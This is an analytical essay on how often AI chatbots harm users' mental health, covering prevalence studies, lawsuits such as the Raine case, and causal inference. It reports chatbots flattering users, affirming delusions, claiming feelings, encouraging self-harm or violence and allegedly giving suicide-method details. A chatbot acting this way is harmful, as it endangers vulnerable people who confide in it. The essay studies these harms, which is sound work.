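OpenAI also reported that in one test of over 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, its new model behaved as the company wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to make the models fail, and it says that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, so we can't conclude from the 27% that the old model failed nearly three quarters of people with psychosis. For ordinary use, OpenAI gave only the relative improvement, a 65% drop in responses that fell short of its standards. That could be a drop from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

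Researchers from the University of Toronto and Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, used software to search almost 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment", which includes distorting users' sense of reality and pushing them into actions. They found a severe potential for distorting reality in about one conversation in 1,300, or roughly 1,150 conversations, and for distorting actions in about one in 6,000, or roughly 250.

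Some of the coverage dropped the word "potential". In *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens*, Tangermann writes that one in 1,300 conversations "led to reality distortion", though he explains later that the researchers had not confirmed any harm. The headline presents a study of risky conversations as a study of how often people become psychotic. Here the press reported the denominator correctly but misdescribed what the researchers had counted.

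Moderate and severe cases in the study also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. Users rated the potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than the rest. People who are pleased with a conversation have no reason to complain about it, so these ratings support the argument that many harms go unreported because the victims don't recognise them.

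### A survey of friends and relatives

Scott Alexander had no access to conversations, so he surveyed readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, about the people they knew. Readers agreed to take the survey without knowing its subject, which should have stopped people with a story to tell from volunteering in large numbers. Of the 4,156 respondents, 1.7% said that someone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis.

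He defined "close" as the respondent, family, co-workers and the respondent's 100 closest friends, and assumed this came to 150 people per respondent. The survey therefore covered about 623,400 people, among whom readers reported 77 cases, or one in 8,000. Since chatbots had been popular for only about a year, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to one in 10,000. Only a tenth of the cases he could classify involved people with no known risk factors who had become fully psychotic, which gave him the stricter figure of one in 100,000.

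Alexander tested this method by also asking how many people close to the respondents had an identical twin or were called Michael. The answers implied rates of 0.3% for twins and 1.2% for Michaels, and the true figures are about 0.4% and 1.3%. So respondents can count their acquaintances reasonably well.

The test doesn't show that readers can diagnose psychosis. People know whether a friend is called Michael, but a friend who believes that his chatbot has awakened may tell nobody, and a reader who has seen the news may blame ChatGPT for an ordinary manic episode. Of the 66 descriptions that were clear enough to classify, six did not seem psychotic. The strict figure is especially uncertain because it rests on six people, and chance alone could easily have made that two or twelve. Alexander offers his numbers as an order-of-magnitude estimate for a condition that nobody else had tried to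 measure.

### Patient records at Vanderbilt

*What to make of AI psychosis* (Harvard Gazette, April 2026) reported that the psychiatrist John Torous had expected a wave of patients after reading about AI psychosis in the news, but it never came. By contrast, clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee thought they were seeing more patients with delusions about AI, so they checked their records.

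Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and their colleagues published the results in *JAMA Psychiatry* on 7 October 2026. As Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports, they started with all 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. They searched the records for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then kept the 73 patients who had a diagnosis of psychosis and whose notes actually concerned AI. According to the abstract of the preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, three raters read the notes and divided these patients into three groups.

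| Group | Patients | What the notes said about chatbots | In their first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis | 28 | Chatbot use had made symptoms worse | 17 (61%) |
| Neutral use | 17 | Ordinary use, such as looking for recipes | 3 (18%) |
| Delusions about AI | 28 | No recorded use | 8 (29%) |

The 28 patients with AI psychosis were 0.013% of all the mental health patients, or one in about 7,700.

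The raters also judged the chatbot's role in each of these cases, using categories the researchers had chosen in advance. In 18 cases it was an amplifier, reinforcing distorted ideas the patient already had. In six it was the object of the delusion, and in only three was it a catalyst, setting off symptoms in someone who had been well. Sources disagree about the remaining case. *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (Лищук, 2026), a Russian news report, lists the chatbot as a co-author, meaning that it had developed a harmful story with the patient, while *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article, lists the case as unclassified.

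The 28 patients in the third group had delusions about AI, but their notes mentioned no chatbot use. People with psychosis have long worked the technology around them into their delusions, including radio and television, so some of these patients would presumably have had similar delusions about something else. A reporter or database editor who treated every delusion about AI as AI psychosis would have doubled the count. But a patient whose notes don't mention a chatbot may still have used one. If all 28 had, and it had made them worse, the true count would be 56.

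That is one reason to think 0.013% is too low. Lee notes that psychiatrists don't routinely ask about chatbots, and a conversation nobody asks about never gets into the notes. If clinicians had recorded chatbot use in only one of every ten relevant cases, the true number would be 280 and the rate 0.13%. The search could also have missed notes that described a chatbot in other words. Hospital records also leave out everyone who never sought treatment, including anyone who died without seeking it. The lawsuits have almost the opposite selection, since deaths are prominent among them.

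The study could also have overcounted harms. The raters judged from notes whether a chatbot had made someone worse, using a rating system that no one has validated in clinical use. A patient whose psychosis was already developing might have talked to ChatGPT more because he was getting ill. Lee reports that Sheffield herself says the study can't establish whether chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

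The high share of first episodes is the study's most interesting result. Sheffield told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, which could make an always-available chatbot both attractive and risky. Лищук reports that the groups did not differ significantly in their histories of psychiatric hospital stays, medication or suicide attempts. But as Lee notes, new patients usually have a longer first interview, so their chatbot use is more likely to come up. The patients with AI psychosis were also younger, and young people probably use chatbots more. Either could explain part of the difference.

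The study is weaker evidence about GPT-4o, the model at issue in most of the California cases. Twenty-four of the study's 28 cases came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, and the researchers connect this with the model's well-known tendency to flatter users. But 23 of the study's 40 months also came after the release, and ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. With that much growth, most cases would have come after the release even if the risk to each user had never changed. Doctors had also read much more about AI psychosis by then and may have been quicker to record it.

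Torous's experience is consistent with this. Twenty-four cases in 23 months is about one a month for a whole medical centre, so an individual psychiatrist could easily have seen none. Lee quotes Iris Sommer, who did not work on the study, as finding the number of cases surprisingly small and urging caution about the term.

### Four million poor responses

Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots give a poor response when American users seek support. A poor response is one that encourages suicide or self-harm or fails to discourage it.

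| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a poor response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Rate of poor responses | 60% | 33% |

Because the number of conversations tripled, the number of poor responses grew by two thirds even though the rate nearly halved. Someone could truthfully say either that chatbots were failing more suicidal people than ever or that they had become much safer.

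Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of these conversations rather than counting them. They took their estimates of how many people in the United States used any chatbot in a given week (34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025) and multiplied them by OpenAI's 0.15% to get the number of relevant conversations. They then applied a failure rate for the version of ChatGPT that most people were using at the time: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

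When applied to single weeks, the same inputs imply about 31,000 poor responses a week in January 2024 (0.15% of 34 million, times 60%) and about 29,000 in December 2025, when there were seven times as many users. On these assumptions, the weekly number rose steeply until the summer of 2025, then fell back to about where it started. The yearly totals don't show this, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

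The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The 0.15% applies to every week of both years and to every chatbot, although OpenAI reported it only for ChatGPT and only in October 2025.
- Each of these users has one relevant conversation a week. Some will have several, and a conversation that lasts for weeks may count more than once.
- Other companies' chatbots fail as often as ChatGPT. This became more important as OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60%. Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers, had 45 million monthly users in 2025.
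- ChatGPT users stay with the default model, and its failure rate does not depend on the length of the conversation.
- The failure rates that OpenAI found in its tests also apply to ordinary conversations.

The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because the percentages come from tests for which OpenAI chose difficult conversations, and OpenAI says these don't represent normal traffic. The number of poor responses could be far below 4 million. If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often as the test conversations, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000.

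The direction of the trend is more reliable, since an error that affects both years equally cancels out when one year is divided by the other. OpenAI also reports an improvement in ordinary use. It estimates that poor responses about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% after its latest changes, close to the 61% fall in the test, though both numbers come from the company. Allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, Mengesha and colleagues put a 59% probability on exposure rising while the rate fell, 10% on the rate getting worse, and 32% on the trends being too flat to classify.

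A chatbot can respond poorly without anyone being injured. For example, it might answer someone's suicidal thoughts with sympathy but never suggest getting help, and the person might phone a friend the next morning. That conversation would still count as one of the 4 million. Professionals also disagree about what a good response looks like. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

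To estimate injuries from the number of poor responses, researchers would need evidence about what caused each outcome, so they could count the people who were harmed but would otherwise have been safe. Without that evidence, we can learn little about how many injuries are missing from the OECD monitor by comparing the 4 million with the three individual cases left in it for 2025. A hospital's count of late doses of medicine would also be far larger than its count of patients harmed by a late dose.

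### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The results range from about 0.01% to 33%, but the researchers were not measuring the same thing and getting different answers.

| Source | Counted | Out of | Period | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users with signs of suicidal planning or intent | ChatGPT's weekly users | One week | 0.15% | The company |
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT's weekly users | One week | 0.07% | The company |
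| Anthropic, as reported by Tangermann | Conversations with severe potential to distort reality | Claude conversations | A sample of about 1.5 million | 0.08% | The company and a university |
| Astral Codex Ten | People whom readers thought had AI psychosis | Readers' families, colleagues and friends | About a year | 0.012% | A psychiatrist surveying his readers |
| Vanderbilt, as reported by Psychiatric News | Patients whose psychosis seemed worse after chatbot use | Mental health patients at one centre | 40 months | 0.013% | University clinicians |
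| Mengesha and colleagues | Conversations with a poor response | US conversations about suicide or self-harm | 2025 | 33% | Outside researchers, using OpenAI's figures |

The near match between OpenAI's 0.07% and Anthropic's 0.08% is misleading because the first is a share of users and the second is a share of conversations. If a typical user had 20 conversations a week, each with the same one-in-1,300 risk, 1.5% of users would have at least one conversation of the kind Anthropic counted in a given week, which is about 20 times OpenAI's figure. If a few heavy users had most of these conversations, the share would be much lower. Another difference is that OpenAI looked for signs of illness in the user, while Anthropic looked at how the conversation might affect the user's beliefs.

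The survey and the Vanderbilt study both found a rate of roughly one in 8,000, but the two results come closer to contradicting each other than to confirming each other. People receiving mental health care should be much more prone to AI psychosis than the average friend of a blog reader, and Vanderbilt's figure covers more than three years instead of one. If both rates were right and meant the same thing, psychiatric patients would be no more at risk than anyone else. More likely, Vanderbilt's clinicians missed many cases, the blog's readers used a much looser definition, or both.

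The choice of denominator can also change a rate a lot, even when the facts are the same. Many of Vanderbilt's 215,712 patients came for depression or anxiety and had never been psychotic. If 5% had a psychotic illness, the same 28 cases would be 0.26% of those patients. The rate among psychotic patients who used chatbots heavily would be higher still, and is probably the one psychiatrists would most like to know.

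Percentages from a collection of harm reports do not measure how common a harm is, because everyone in the collection was selected for harm. Lee describes an analysis by Morrin and colleagues of 185 such reports, of which 102 (55%) involved delusional beliefs. The 55% is the share among people who came forward, not the risk of delusions.

### What the rates mean for the four views

The measurements support part of the view that the record exaggerates harm. The share of chatbot users who lose touch with reality is far smaller than news coverage might lead a reader to believe. OpenAI's 0.07% includes people who show possible signs of illness for any reason, and the two attempts to count AI psychosis itself produced rates several times lower.

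They also provide some of the best evidence so far that most harm goes unrecorded. Hudon and colleagues found 36 separate cases in a review of news articles. Vanderbilt's clinicians found 28 at a single medical centre, without relying on anyone to sue or call a reporter. The comparison is rough, because the review covered only the first 100 results of each search and some of the Vanderbilt cases were less severe. But Vanderbilt treats a tiny share of the world's psychiatric patients, so unless it is very unusual, the press has missed nearly all such cases.

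If ChatGPT made things worse for one in 1,000 of the 490,000 users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, that would be 490 people, about 15 times the number of suits in the coordinated California litigation. Nobody knows whether one in 1,000 is too high or too low.

OpenAI flags as many users for emotional attachment as for suicidal planning, 0.15% in each case, but lawsuits and news stories are overwhelmingly about deaths and delusions. This at most suggests that they underrepresent harm from attachment, because the two thresholds may not be equally strict and attachment to a chatbot is not always harmful. The Vanderbilt results are better evidence of selection. Complaints often describe a mentally healthy person whom a chatbot made ill, and lawyers have reason to prefer such clients, since a history of mental illness gives the defence another explanation. Only three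 of Vanderbilt's 28 patients fit that description. The typical patient was already becoming ill, and the chatbot seemed to make the illness worse.

None of these chatbot rates came from a lawsuit, which is some evidence against the idea that litigation is the main way to uncover hidden harm. But three of the six rows in the table come from companies that chose what to publish, and a fourth relies on OpenAI's numbers. OpenAI reported how much its failure rate had improved in ordinary conversations without reporting the rate itself. It must have estimated the rate before and after to calculate the improvement, and the plaintiffs in California could ask for both estimates in discovery.

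## Whether the chatbot caused the outcome

Even a complete list of people who died or became psychotic while using a chatbot wouldn't show how many would have done so anyway. Proving that chatbots can cause a given kind of harm (general causation) doesn't prove that a chatbot caused it in a particular case (specific causation). Smoking causes lung cancer, but a few of the smokers who get it would have got it even if they had never smoked.

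### What a plaintiff has to prove

In American lawsuits over drugs and similar products, a plaintiff usually needs expert evidence of general causation, meaning that the product can cause the kind of harm alleged. Before a jury hears the experts, the judge decides whether their methods are reliable enough. In the social media litigation, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles let 10 of the plaintiffs' 11 experts on general causation testify, as Bronstad reported in *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs’ Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025). She ruled on their methods, not on whether social media harms teenagers. The ChatGPT plaintiffs will probably have to meet the same requirement.

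To prove specific causation, the plaintiff must show that the product more likely than not contributed to her injury. California juries decide whether it was a "substantial factor", meaning more than a remote or trivial one. It needn't be the main cause, but it generally doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it. Causation is harder to prove in suicide cases because American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own independent act, which breaks the causal link to anything the defendant did earlier, though they recognise exceptions.

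A study of a whole population can help with an individual case. If users of a product suffer some harm RR times as often as similar people who don't use it, the share of the harmed users who owe their injury to the product is

(RR − 1) / RR

With an RR of 1.5 the share is a third, and with an RR of 2 it is a half. Some courts have therefore treated a doubled risk as the point at which statistics alone can make a plaintiff's case more likely than not. But the formula assumes that the product never protects anyone, and chatbots may well protect some people. If ChatGPT talked 300 people out of suicide in a year and pushed another 300 into it, RR would be 1 and the formula would give zero, even though ChatGPT had caused 300 deaths.

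Verdicts, settlements and scientific conclusions can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. A jury decides what one defendant owes one plaintiff, using the evidence the two sides chose to present, and it needs to be only slightly more than 50% sure. If juries found for the plaintiff in ten cases, each with a 60% chance that the claim was true, about four of the verdicts would be wrong. Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) notes that state courts in California and New Mexico held social media companies liable for harm to minors in March 2026. Those courts did not measure how the platforms affect the average teenager.

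A settlement is even weaker evidence of causation, because each side settles to avoid a risk. Pfizer paid about $273 million to settle lawsuits over varenicline, and a large clinical trial later found no significant increase in psychiatric harm. Sewell Setzer's mother overcame the first legal challenges to her claims of defective design and failure to warn, but according to a legal article on Mondaq, the case settled before the court reached the merits.

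Scientists usually want to know the average effect over many people, and they don't claim to have found one until chance is an unlikely explanation for their results. That caution suits courts less well, because they have to decide the case in front of them even if nobody has done the research. A jury could reasonably find for a family while scientists still regarded general causation as unproven, although that lack of proof might lead a judge to keep the case from reaching a jury.

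### Deaths that would have happened anyway

About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. Among 100 million people with that rate, about 14,000 would die by suicide in a year even if chatbots had no effect on anyone.

The real number of users is of the same order of magnitude. In the petition attached to the San Francisco Superior Court's coordination order, the plaintiffs' lawyers put ChatGPT's weekly users in the United States at 67.7 million in August 2025. That implies about 9,500 suicides a year among them, or 180 a week. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that all chatbots together had 243 million weekly American users by December 2025, which implies about 34,000 suicides a year.

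These figures are rough because chatbot users are not a random sample of Americans. They tend to be younger, and teenagers die by suicide less often than middle-aged and elderly men. But people who are lonely or depressed may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. If ChatGPT users' suicide rate were half the national rate, the expected number would be about 4,700 a year, and if it were double, about 19,000.

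Many of those people would have used ChatGPT only for things like recipes and homework. But if one in ten had told it about suicidal thoughts, about 950 families a year could find a distressing conversation on a dead relative's phone, even if ChatGPT had contributed to none of the deaths. That is nearly 30 times the number of suits in the coordinated California litigation, and some of those suits are not about deaths.

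The same goes for psychosis. Roughly 25 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year. At that rate, there would be about 17,000 new cases a year among ChatGPT's American users.

Chatbots may still cause some deaths, and the effect could easily go unnoticed among this many coincidental ones. If ChatGPT caused 500 extra deaths a year, the total among its American users would rise from 9,500 to 10,000. The national total rose by about 2,200 between 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so another 500 would not stand out.

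A count of deaths among users is therefore very weak evidence of whether chatbots caused them. Better evidence has to come from the content of the conversations and from comparing people who had them with people who did not.

### What each side quotes from Adam Raine's conversations

Adam Raine's parents and OpenAI cite different counts from the same months of conversation. In their complaint, the parents count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, and say that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI says ChatGPT referred Adam to help more than 100 times.

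ChatGPT usually writes much longer messages than the user, so it will tend to use any given word more often. A reply that urges someone to ring a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, so some of the 1,275 mentions are probably in replies that OpenAI counts in its own favour.

The number of referrals to help is also hard to interpret. A hundred good replies don't undo the harm of one that helps someone to die, and a teenager who has seen the same advice dozens of times may have stopped reading it.

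The 377 flags are better evidence of what OpenAI could have known than of what caused the death. According to Tech Policy Press, 181 of the flagged messages scored above 50% on the software's confidence measure, and 23 scored above 90%. Those scores are important to a claim that the company ignored a danger, but the software would have flagged the same messages from a boy whom ChatGPT was helping.

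Charbel Habib told KQED that "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. His son had written a line about "the flourishing mind" on the back of a painting. If he made the painting after those sessions, the line is better evidence than the word count that the conversations had affected how he thought.

The Raines also make a before-and-after argument. The *First Amended Complaint* by their lawyers, Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI loosened its rules on discussing suicide on 12 February 2025, and that Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, with a tenfold increase in messages containing self-harm language. The timing fits their account, but a teenager who was becoming more depressed might also have talked to ChatGPT more. And if "a few dozen" means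 about 30, his total use also grew tenfold, so the share of his messages containing self-harm language may not have risen.

OpenAI's strongest evidence on cause is Adam's own statements. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court he had described several years of risk factors from before he used ChatGPT, including recurring suicidal thoughts. OpenAI argued that reading the conversations in full shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death.

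Such a history makes a later suicide more likely with or without a chatbot, which weakens the parents' case but doesn't refute it. Suppose that out of 1,000 teenagers with a history like Adam's, five would die by suicide within a year if they never used ChatGPT, and ten would if they did. ChatGPT would then have caused half of the ten deaths, even though all ten teenagers had earlier risk factors.

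A few passages may matter more than any of the totals. The Raines' lawyers allege that ChatGPT gave Adam practical information about methods and discouraged him from leaving a sign that his family might find. If his family would have seen the sign and stepped in, that reply took away a real chance of rescue. A jury would need to read the messages before and after it and judge whether he would otherwise have left the sign.

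At first outsiders couldn't check either side's account. OpenAI submitted the transcripts to the court under seal in November 2025 and limited what it quoted in public. It said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint used "selective portions of his chats that require more context". On 17 December OpenAI added that the Raines had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision on what to make public. The family's choice suggests they don't think the wider record would ruin their case, but readers still depend on what the family and the court release.

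No court has yet accepted or rejected either account. According to the 2026 legal article on Mondaq, the court in the Raine case had not resolved duty, defect or causation. The February 2026 coordination order barred further challenges to the complaints until a new judge took over, which delayed any ruling on whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a valid claim.

### Conversations that ended safely

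Adam's conversations became public because he died. Equally disturbing conversations rarely reach a lawyer or a reporter if the user recovers. Because cases are selected on the outcome, researchers cannot tell whether a harmful reply raised anyone's risk by studying only the logs of people who died.

Imagine 100,000 users with suicidal thoughts, of whom 100 die within a year. Investigators read those 100 people's logs and find a harmful reply in 80 of them. What this means depends on how many of the survivors got harmful replies too:

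| | If 80% of survivors got a harmful reply | If 20% of survivors did |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among users who got one | 80 of 80,000 (0.1%) | 80 of 20,060 (0.4%) |
| Deaths among users who did not | 20 of 20,000 (0.1%) | 20 of 79,940 (0.025%) |

Harmful replies made no difference to the death rate on the left, but on the right, users who got one were 16 times as likely to die as those who didn't. The investigators would have read the same 100 logs in both cases. Even the 16-fold difference wouldn't prove that the replies caused the deaths, because people who are more determined to die may ask the questions most likely to produce a harmful reply.

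### Nineteen people and 391,562 messages

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who had suffered delusions while using chatbots. The researchers believe it is the first in-depth study of such logs. It gives far more detail than any lawsuit has, but, like the lawsuits, it selects cases by their outcome.

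Between September 2025 and January 2026, researchers collected chat logs from people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some volunteers responded to public announcements or heard about the study from others, and many came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by chatbots. Journalists referred several, and some had already appeared in prominent news stories. The researchers then excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. So everyone in the sample had a bad experience, and all but those whose relatives supplied the logs recognised it as one and were willing to share it.

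A language model sorted the 391,562 messages using 28 labels, such as whether a user showed delusional thinking. In a check on 560 messages, it agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. Agreement was much worse for some labels, and barely better than chance for whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic: they flattered the user or affirmed what the user said. In 21% of the chatbots' messages, the chatbot implied that it was conscious or had feelings. Of the users' messages, 15.5% showed delusional thinking. The researchers checked by hand every message that the model had labelled as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. After the suicidal messages, chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56% of the time, and encouraged or assisted self-harm 10% of the time (about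 seven cases). They encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases according to the paper's introduction, though a later passage gives 17%.

This is evidence for part of general causation. It shows that popular chatbots have repeatedly endorsed delusions in actual use and have sometimes encouraged people who were thinking of hurting themselves or others. A company can no longer plausibly argue that such replies exist only in tests or in lawyers' excerpts.

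However, the study has no comparison group, so it can't show that these replies made anyone ill. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, which was known for flattering users generally. If 70% of its messages to healthy users were also sycophantic, the figure for these 19 people would not help explain why they became deluded.

The length of the logs also makes some of the results less surprising. Every participant saw a chatbot misrepresent its abilities or claim to be sentient, but the logs averaged more than 20,000 messages per participant, presumably about half of them from the chatbot. If a chatbot did something in only one reply in 1,000, a person who got 10,000 replies would almost certainly see it, while someone who got 100 would have about a 10% chance of seeing it.

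The direction of causation is also uncertain. Conversations went on more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Moore and colleagues say that romantic talk could keep people chatting or could result from their already being absorbed. Chatbots were 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest soon after a user had done so. The researchers read this as a sign that chatbots encouraged users' beliefs, but the chatbots could often have just been following the user's lead.

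The researchers had no diagnoses or medical outcomes for the participants, and only four of the 19 gave their age and sex. They state that their results are correlations. Even a chat log covering months of someone's thoughts may not show that he had stopped sleeping or was taking a new drug.

### What a medical history adds

Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had both kinds of evidence for one patient. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional who came to believe that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. She asked ChatGPT to help her find it. ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. It later told her that she was not crazy but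 "at the edge of something", and hours after that she was in a psychiatric hospital.

A news story could accurately report that a medical professional with no history of psychosis lost touch with reality after ChatGPT encouraged her delusion, yet omit other possible contributing factors in her medical records. She had diagnoses of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she was taking a stimulant. She had gone 36 hours without proper sleep while on call, then stayed up another night with the chatbot. She also described a long-standing tendency towards magical thinking. Sleep loss and stimulants can both contribute to psychosis, but news stories about such cases very rarely mention any explanation besides the chatbot.

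Three months later she became psychotic again, which allows a rough comparison:

| | First episode | Second episode |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 36-hour deficit, then another sleepless night | Little sleep because of air travel |
| Stimulant medication | Taking it | Taking it again after a break |
| Antipsychotic medication | Had never needed it | Had stopped taking it |
| Chatbot | GPT-4o, which encouraged the delusion | GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate" |
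| Hospital stay | Seven days | Three days |

Her delusions returned largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, and Pierre and colleagues say this supports the possibility that its role was more coincidental than causal. But people who have had one psychotic episode are more likely to have another, and her second again involved her brother. If ChatGPT helped bring on the first, it may have contributed indirectly to the second. Pierre and colleagues also concluded from the logs that ChatGPT had "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" before her first hospital stay, unlike a television that merely features in someone's delusion.

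One of them, Karthik Sarma, sees three possible links between chatbots and psychosis, as López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Heavy chatbot use could be a symptom. Sarma has a patient who takes a lot of showers when he is becoming manic, and the showers don't cause the mania. Chatbots could also trigger psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, or make it start sooner or become more severe in people who would have developed it anyway. The clinicians at Vanderbilt put most of their cases closest to the last possibility, but they too were judging from notes.

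Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved in Ms. A's care, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause. Most psychiatrists would probably say the same of any single influence on a psychotic episode. That would not defeat a lawsuit in California, where being a substantial factor is enough. A court would have more difficulty deciding whether a stimulant and two nights without sleep would have made her ill if she had spent those nights reading old letters from her brother instead of using the chatbot.

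### Studies that could separate cause from coincidence

To test whether harmful chatbot replies raise the risk of suicide, researchers could start with coroners' records instead of lawsuits. In a case-control study, they would compare the chat logs of people who died by suicide with those of similar people who also had suicidal thoughts but did not die. Suicidal people may turn to chatbots for support, so using ordinary users as the comparison group could make even a helpful chatbot appear to raise the risk. The people rating the replies should not know which users died.

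If a fifth of the controls had received a harmful reply, a study of about 170 deaths and 170 controls would have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of suicide. If only 2% had, the study would need about 1,200 of each. There would be enough cases, since perhaps 9,500 of ChatGPT's American users die by suicide each year. Getting complete logs for both groups would be harder, because relatives and survivors would have to consent, and users may have deleted the conversations that mattered most.

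Existing research on psychiatric records doesn't establish whether chatbots caused patients' outcomes. Moore and colleagues cite a review of case notes by Olsen and others, which found 38 patients whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed. The Vanderbilt study compared groups of patients, but all of them had psychosis, so it can't show whether chatbot users are more likely to develop it.

Comparing each person's periods of heavy and light chatbot use would remove many differences between people, including genes, childhood and long-standing illness. Suppose patients spent 10% of their weeks using a chatbot heavily. If heavy use made no difference, about 10% of psychotic episodes should begin in those weeks. If 30% began then, the risk would be nearly four times as high in heavy weeks as in light ones.

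This design does not control for anything that changes from week to week, such as sleep, medication or a break-up. Researchers using it could also mistake a symptom for a cause, as in Sarma's example of the showers, because someone in the early stages of mania may stay up all night talking to a chatbot. To see whether heavy use began before the first symptoms, they would need dated chat logs and medical records for the same people, and ideally sleep records. According to López González, scientists at UCSF and Stanford have planned a study that will compare patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records. The study could provide these dates, although its stated aims are to learn how chatbot use affects people who are already ill and to find warning signs in the logs.

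Studying model updates avoids part of this problem, because a company updates its chatbot on a date unrelated to any one user's health. Ms. A's account, for example, moved to GPT-5 automatically. In OpenAI's own tests, the newer models gave far fewer poor replies about suicide than the older ones. If poor replies cause deaths, deaths among ChatGPT users should have fallen after August 2025 relative to deaths among similar people who did not use it.

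Such a study would need to know who used which model and when. Some paying users went back to GPT-4o, which remained available until February 2026, and they may have been the most attached to it. The study could also detect only a fairly large effect. About 4,700 American users would be expected to die by suicide in six months, and the totals for two such periods could differ by 190 through chance alone. National statistics don't record which of the dead used ChatGPT, and the totals for the whole country could differ by more than 400 through chance. Hospital visits for self-harm would be easier to study because they are much more common than deaths. Moore and colleagues had too few logs from GPT-4o and GPT-5 to compare the two, but they found that GPT-5 still produced sycophantic and delusional messages.

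Randomised trials give the clearest evidence of cause. Moore and colleagues describe one in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than similar people on a waiting list. The trial tested a specialised product on common symptoms, so we can learn little from it about whether a general chatbot sometimes contributes to a suicide. A trial large enough to detect a doubling of the ordinary suicide rate would need about 170,000 people in each group for a year, and no ethics committee would let researchers give half of them a chatbot they expected to be dangerous.

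AI companies could get better evidence on whether chatbots cause harm by giving a safer version to a random share of users before releasing it to everyone. They have enough users to do this, and nobody would get a worse chatbot than they already had. A company could then check whether users with the safer version wrote fewer messages about self-harm than other users over the following months. To find out whether fewer of them died, it would have to link their accounts to death records, which would require strong privacy protections and probably the help of a public health agency.

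## How the selection can be measured and corrected

Nobody knows the probability that each kind of harm gets recorded. If researchers knew it, they could estimate the total number of harms by dividing the number of recorded cases by that probability. With a probability anywhere between 0.01% and 0.1%, 100 recorded cases could represent 100,000 to a million harms. Researchers can either work around the unknown probability or try to measure it.

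### Counts as a minimum

The most cautious way to use a count is as a lower bound. When Mengesha and colleagues estimate how much of a certain kind of harm occurred, they rule out any number below what is already on record. This requires first removing duplicates and mistaken cases. If ten of a database's 50 entries are duplicates and a quarter of the other 40 wrongly blame AI, the lower bound is 30.

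A minimum is enough to refute a claim that something never happens, and it is sometimes enough to act on. A regulator can recall a toaster after 30 fires without knowing the total. But a minimum reveals very little about scale. The OECD monitor's cleaned entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2025 covered four people. That is a valid minimum for the 4 million poor responses that the researchers estimated, but it is almost no help in arriving at that estimate.

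### Comparing one period with another

Trends need less information than totals. Dividing one year's recorded cases by the previous year's gives

change in recorded cases = change in exposure × change in harm rate × change in recording probability

If the recording probability stays the same, the last term equals one and drops out, even if the probability is tiny and unknown. A burst of publicity breaks this:

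| | Year 1 | Year 2, recording unchanged | Year 2, after publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Recording probability | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Harms that happened | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |

Someone who sees only the recorded cases can't tell a 50% rise in harm from a 25% fall.

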